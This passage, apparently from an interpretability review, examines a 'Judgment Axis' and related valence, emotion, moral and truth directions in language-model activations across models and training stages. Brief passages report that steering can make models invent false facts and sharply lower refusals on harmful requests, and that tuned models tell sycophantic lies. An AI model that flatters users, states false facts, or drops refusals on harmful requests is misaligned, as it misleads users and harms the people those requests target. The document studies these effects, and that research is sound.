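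Yu and colleagues' comparison between foundations removes whatever the foundations share, so it can't reveal a general moral direction. Their comparison with social norms keeps what distinguishes moral violations from breaches of etiquette, but removes what both kinds of violation have in common. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison with neutral sentences keeps all of these features, along with any difference in emotional tone. Neither approach is wrong, but cosines from the two can't be compared.

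The contrast also determines whether a study is about judgment. A direction for loyalty distinguishes sentences about loyalty, including those about betraying friends, from other sentences, so it represents the kind of moral concern rather than approval or disapproval. A model could therefore have separate directions for the moral foundations and still have one shared axis for approval and disapproval.

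Testing this would require a different contrast. Within each foundation, researchers would subtract the average activation for acts that violate it from the average for acts that uphold it, then compare the resulting directions with one another and with the Judgment Axis. A stricter test would use LEACE to erase the difference between loyalty and betrayal from the model's activations. If researchers could then no longer distinguish kindness from cruelty in those activations, the foundations would share a verdict direction, even if they differ in other ways.

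## Repeating the test across models and training stages

Most of the evidence for the Judgment Axis comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If other models had no such axis, we could conclude little about how language models in general make judgments. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the extraction and steering in seven more models, and other researchers have looked for related axes elsewhere.

### What counts as the same axis

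We can't directly compare Qwen2.5-14B's axis with Llama-3.1-8B's, because the first has 5,120 numbers and the second has 4,096. Even models with activations of the same length use the entries differently. The entries are largely arbitrary, since we could rotate every activation in a model and adjust the weights that read and write them, and the model would still give the same answers.

For example, a quarter turn in two dimensions changes the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1) and the activation (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Every entry changes, but the projection is still 3. So we can compare scores across models, but not the directions themselves.

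An axis can therefore be the same in two models only in a functional sense. The same method should find it at a similar relative depth, it should rank shared items similarly, and steering along it should have similar effects. Lu and colleagues report the method, the depth and the steering for all eight models, but not how well two models' scores agree on the same items. Words such as "gain" and "loss" would suit that comparison better than opinions, because two models could have the same axis and still disagree about abortion.

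Researchers can also use Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best lines up one model's activations with another's, and then compare directions. With few items and thousands of dimensions, a rotation can produce a good match by chance. Researchers therefore need to test the match on new items or compare it with a baseline in which the items are shuffled.

### Eight models from four families

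Lu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one model each from Mistral, Meta and Google. At the chosen layers, the similarity between the opinion axes from the letter and rating prompts ranged from 0.703 to 0.852. The table shows each chosen layer's depth, the slopes for steering the two kinds of ratings, and the models' accuracy on the alphabetical-order reasoning task without steering.

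| Model (instruction-tuned) | Depth of chosen layer | Slope, opinion ratings | Slope, headline ratings | Accuracy, alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74% | 0.552 | 0.765 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.769 | 0.821 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 0.839 | 0.839 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 0.855 | 0.913 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 0.758 | 0.834 | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.533 | 0.696 | 52% |
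| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.911 | 0.670 | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 0.661 | 0.795 | 50% |

Steering toward support made headline ratings more positive in all eight models. If the axis had nothing to do with headlines, we would expect this in about half of them, and the probability of seeing it in eight independent models would be 1 in 256. But the Qwen2.5 models come from one developer and probably share much of their training data, so the evidence is closer to four independent successes, which would have a probability of 1 in 16.

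In six of the eight models, headline ratings followed the steering more closely than did ratings of the opinions used to produce the axis. This doesn't show that the axis represents sentiment. If the slopes are correlations, they also depend on how much the ratings vary from item to item, and a model's opinions may vary more than its judgments of headlines.

Lu and colleagues set the range of steering strengths separately for each model, so the slopes don't show which models are easier to steer either. They found that steering causes coherent hallucinations in large models as well as small ones, but for the same reason this doesn't show that large models are equally susceptible to steering of a given strength.

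The chosen layer is at least 60% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model, but at most 54% of the way through the other three. Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.967 between the chosen layer's number and the total number of layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because picking a layer at random between 42% and 74% of each model's depth would typically give a correlation of about 0.9.

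Lu and colleagues required models to score at least 80% without steering on the alphabetical-order reasoning task. Four of the eight models failed, including all three from outside the Qwen2.5 family, so the finding that steering makes models invent false facts about the alphabet comes only from Qwen2.5 models. All eight met the 60% threshold on TruthfulQA, but Qwen2.5-3B met it exactly, with 18 of 30 questions right. Guessing would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

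All eight models came out in 2024 and are instruction-tuned. They are also dense, meaning every token passes through all of a layer's weights.

### Valence axes in other models

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan and colleagues tested valence in a wider range of models, 14 in total. They wrote nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral, and generated 50 paraphrases of each. In each model, they averaged the last-token activations for each story at the next-to-last layer and took the first principal component of the nine averages. They then scored descriptions of 28 film clips along this component and compared the scores with 123 viewers' ratings of how pleasant the clips were.

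| Model | Correlation with viewers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, six sizes from 0.6B to 32B | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.83 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.72 |
| Phi-2 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.28 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.13 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.03 |

The recipe failed in the last three models. All three are small and old, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen3 model is about as small as BLOOM and has a correlation of 0.93. The three models may still have a valence direction. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction with a large effect in Pythia-2.8B, a bigger model from the same family as Pythia-1.4B.

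Agreement between models also depends on the model family. It averaged 0.995 between sizes of Qwen3, but 0.585 between Qwen3 and other models. These figures are presumably correlations between scores, because the activations of most Qwen3 sizes have different numbers of dimensions. Such close agreement within one family is another reason not to count Lu and colleagues' five Qwen2.5 models as five separate replications.

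The valence axis also changes between layers of the same model. The cosine similarity between the axis at the input layer and the axis at the final layer was only 0.291. A valence axis from the next-to-last layer may therefore differ a lot from one in the middle layers, where Lu and colleagues steered.

Radwan and colleagues also found that the recipe produced a working axis for each of 20 concepts other than valence, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for 17 of them. An axis for one concept could often separate examples of another, with an average AUROC of 0.83, although this figure is somewhat inflated because they used whichever end of the axis worked better. Recurrence across models and transfer between concepts are therefore common among concept axes. Some sentiment information also lies outside the valence axis, since a new probe could still read sentiment after they removed it.

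Emotion directions can affect a model's choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and averaged its activations for each emotion. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average across all emotions and removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

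The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They summarized the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The activities' scores on the "blissful" vector correlated with these ratings at 0.71, and their scores on the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

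To test whether the vectors affect the choices, the researchers steered the model's activations on the tokens of half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen over another would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector predicted preferences. A general yes signal couldn't easily explain these results, as with the preference vector in Gemma.

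Emotion in these models has dimensions besides valence. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 27 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and looked for both valence and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. In Llama, the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, though these measure the fit to the same 27 emotions used to find the axes. On 44,728 English words, the correlations with human ratings peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

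Arousal explained less variance than valence but was better for controlling behavior. Steering toward low arousal raised the refusal rate on one set of harmless requests from 20% to 86%, and steering toward high arousal lowered the rate on harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Arousal also controlled sycophancy more cleanly than valence did. Steering along nine random directions had no systematic effect. This is puzzling for the three that lay in the plane of valence and arousal, because a random direction in that plane would usually include a good deal of arousal. Still, these results suggest that the direction of greatest variance may not be the one that matters most for an answer.

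Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used a different method on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They trained a classifier for every pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. In a two-dimensional map of these distances, emotions formed a "V", with neutral near the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. After rotation and rescaling, the maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than maps with shuffled labels did in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3-70B-Instruct but left out other Llama and Qwen models that were poor at recognizing emotions, so the results aren't evidence about models in general.

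Choi and Weber also report that the distances were spread over many dimensions, about 17 in Gemma, where the maximum for 20 emotions is 19. This high count isn't good evidence against a dominant valence axis, because the method pushes it up. The average classifier in Gemma was more than 90% accurate, so most emotions were almost equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points span 19 dimensions.

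### Why valence doesn't settle the question of truth

The emotion studies show that pleasant and unpleasant content differ along a recurring axis. The shared-axis account also requires that the model use this axis to decide whether a statement is true. That does not follow from the emotion studies, because every model could represent valence similarly and still judge alphabetical order along another direction.

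Sun and colleagues suggest that steering changes the model's behavior by changing how likely it is to produce certain words. Words such as "sorry" and "can't", which often begin refusals, occupy a different region of the valence-arousal plane from words such as "sure", so steering can make refusals more or less likely. This explanation also applies to truth. "Right" is a more pleasant word than "wrong", so steering toward positive valence could make "right" more likely without changing what the model represents as true.

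Lu and colleagues' main task avoids this problem, because the answers were M and N or numbers. But all their factual tasks used "right" and "wrong" or "yes" and "no". A better test would extract a valence axis from emotional stories and steer with it while the model judges statements about the alphabet, using two arbitrary letters as the answers. If each letter stood for "true" as often as for "false", and steering still moved the verdicts toward "true", the pleasantness of the answer words couldn't explain the effect. A preference for the favorable verdict still could, so the test would also need reversed questions.

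### Before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by having it imitate good answers and then rewarding it for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Lu and colleagues didn't test base models, but they suggest that their axis probably emerges in pretraining and that later training may refine it.

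The evidence on value entanglement supports the first part of this suggestion. Cho and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. In all six models, projections onto the moral direction correlated with projections onto the grammar and economic directions, so post-training isn't necessary for this overlap. Entanglement in the ratings had almost no correlation with parameter count (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price), but models in the same family tended to have similar levels. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that training methods matter more than size.

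Moral directions also appear very early in training. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for the six moral foundations on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved during its first 36,000 training steps.

| Training step | Average cosine between moral directions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

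The directions became more similar over the first 5,000 steps and then moved slightly apart. No one had rewarded this model for good behavior, so what the directions share must come from predicting text. But the directions separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not good acts from bad ones, so they show when the model begins to represent moral content. A direction for approval could develop later.

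Post-training changes moral directions differently in each model family. Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions, measuring how well each moral foundation's direction separated moral posts from posts about social norms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care grew by 0.35 times the typical spread. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation shrank for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Some of this shrinkage may be an artifact, because the comparison used the layer that worked best in the base model, which favors the base model. The increases are therefore more convincing than the decreases.

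Post-training also had opposite effects on steering in different model families. It made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering along the moral directions, but it made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more responsive, with slopes rising from 0.41 to 1.42 and from 0.13 to 2.62, respectively. The effect of post-training on Qwen models is therefore a poor basis for predicting its effect on other models.

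Post-training seems to reduce how much different kinds of truth share a direction. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The directions for sycophancy and ordinary truth were also more alike in the base models, and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why tuned models are more sycophantic.

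Another explanation is that post-training makes the truth direction partly represent how much a reply pleases the user. In this dataset, both the lies and the honest replies agree with the user, so this change would raise their scores by similar amounts. Differences in how pleasing the replies were would add noise, making the lies harder to detect. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add honest replies that disagree with the user. If the truth direction had come to partly represent pleasing the user, these replies would score lower after post-training than honest replies that agree. If only the representation of sycophantic lies had changed, honest replies would score about the same whether or not they agreed with the user.

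### Word use or reward

Cho and colleagues propose two causes of entanglement and suspect that both contribute. The first is that people use the same words for different kinds of value. We call deeds, sentences and bargains "good", and "right" can mean either morally acceptable or factually correct. A model trained to predict text might represent these meanings in overlapping ways because they appear in similar contexts. The second is reward training, which could lead the model to represent all highly rated answers more similarly, whether raters liked them for being kind, true or well written.

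The results from base models are evidence against reward training being the only cause. But pretraining data can include conversations with chatbots that have already gone through reward training, so it may have influenced base models indirectly.

One result is some evidence against the word-use explanation. If the word "good" links pleasant things to correct sentences, the directions for sentiment and grammaticality should be related in a base model. Reblitz-Richardson's six non-moral concepts included both, and the average cosine across the 15 pairs of directions was only 0.013. However, sentiment and grammaticality could still have a cosine of about 0.2 if the other 14 pairs averaged zero.

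The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If word use creates the shared axis | If reward training creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the opinion, valence and truth axes from a base model | They are already similar | They are much less similar than in the tuned model |
| Compare checkpoints before and after reward training | Little change | The axes become more similar |
| Pretrain small models on text that uses a different word for each sense of "good" and "right" | The axes become less similar | Little change if the reward training is the same |
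| Reward a model for harsh but accurate criticism | Criticism stays at the negative end | Criticism moves toward the positive end |

A base model may not follow instructions such as "Answer only with M or N", in which case there would be no decision for PC1 to capture. The prompt should therefore include several worked examples, and the tuned model should get the same prompt. The checkpoint comparison should separate reward training from the earlier stage in which the model imitates good answers, because the earlier stage may create an axis just by teaching the model to give verdicts.

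Natural languages could replace the artificial text in the third test, but researchers would have to extract and compare the valence and truth axes separately within each language, because valence axes can differ between languages. When Radwan and colleagues extracted valence axes from translations of their stories, the cosine was 0.47 between the English and Spanish axes and only 0.16 between English and French.

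In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), people and models rated 270 emotional situations on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and effort. Models separated the emotions more sharply than people did. In Olmo 3 7B, this pattern was already present after mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and post-training, and different kinds of post-training didn't change it. The study measured ratings rather than activations, so it doesn't show whether the model used one axis, but researchers could test this at each stage by running Lu and colleagues' procedure on the same checkpoints.

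### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Lu and colleagues' replication doesn't include any of these models, but some related results cover them. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the average cosine between moral directions ranged from 0.219 to 0.287 across layers, almost the same as in OLMo-2 1B, which doesn't use a mixture of experts. Yu and colleagues found moral directions in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which does.

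Value entanglement varies widely among these mixture-of-experts models. The correlation between economic ratings and morality was 0.53 in Qwen3-235B-A22B and 0.55 in GLM-4.5 Air, but only 0.05 in GPT-OSS 20B and 0.04 in Kimi K2.5. The mixture-of-experts architecture therefore does not determine whether a model shows entanglement.

Researchers who steer a mixture-of-experts model along the Judgment Axis should scale the steering strength to the size of the model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to activations until the moral probes failed. The probes failed on OLMoE with less than half as much noise as on the dense model, mostly because OLMoE's activations are smaller. When the noise was scaled to the size of the activations, the difference shrank from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.2. A steering strength that is moderate in a dense model could therefore be too strong in a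 mixture-of-experts model.

Lu and colleagues read the axis at the last token of the prompt, where their models were about to give a verdict. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between that point and its answer, so its decision may form much later and may change along the way. *Too Categorical to be Human* includes two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B, but its ratings can't show where their decisions form.

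Researchers could extract one axis at the end of the prompt and another just before the final answer, then track scores on both through the reasoning. If the first axis already predicted the verdict, they could steer along it only until the reasoning begins. Any change in the verdict would then have to come through the reasoning or through what the model had already stored about the prompt, because the steering would have stopped before the answer. Only the developer or someone with special access can run these tests on models whose weights aren't public, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.
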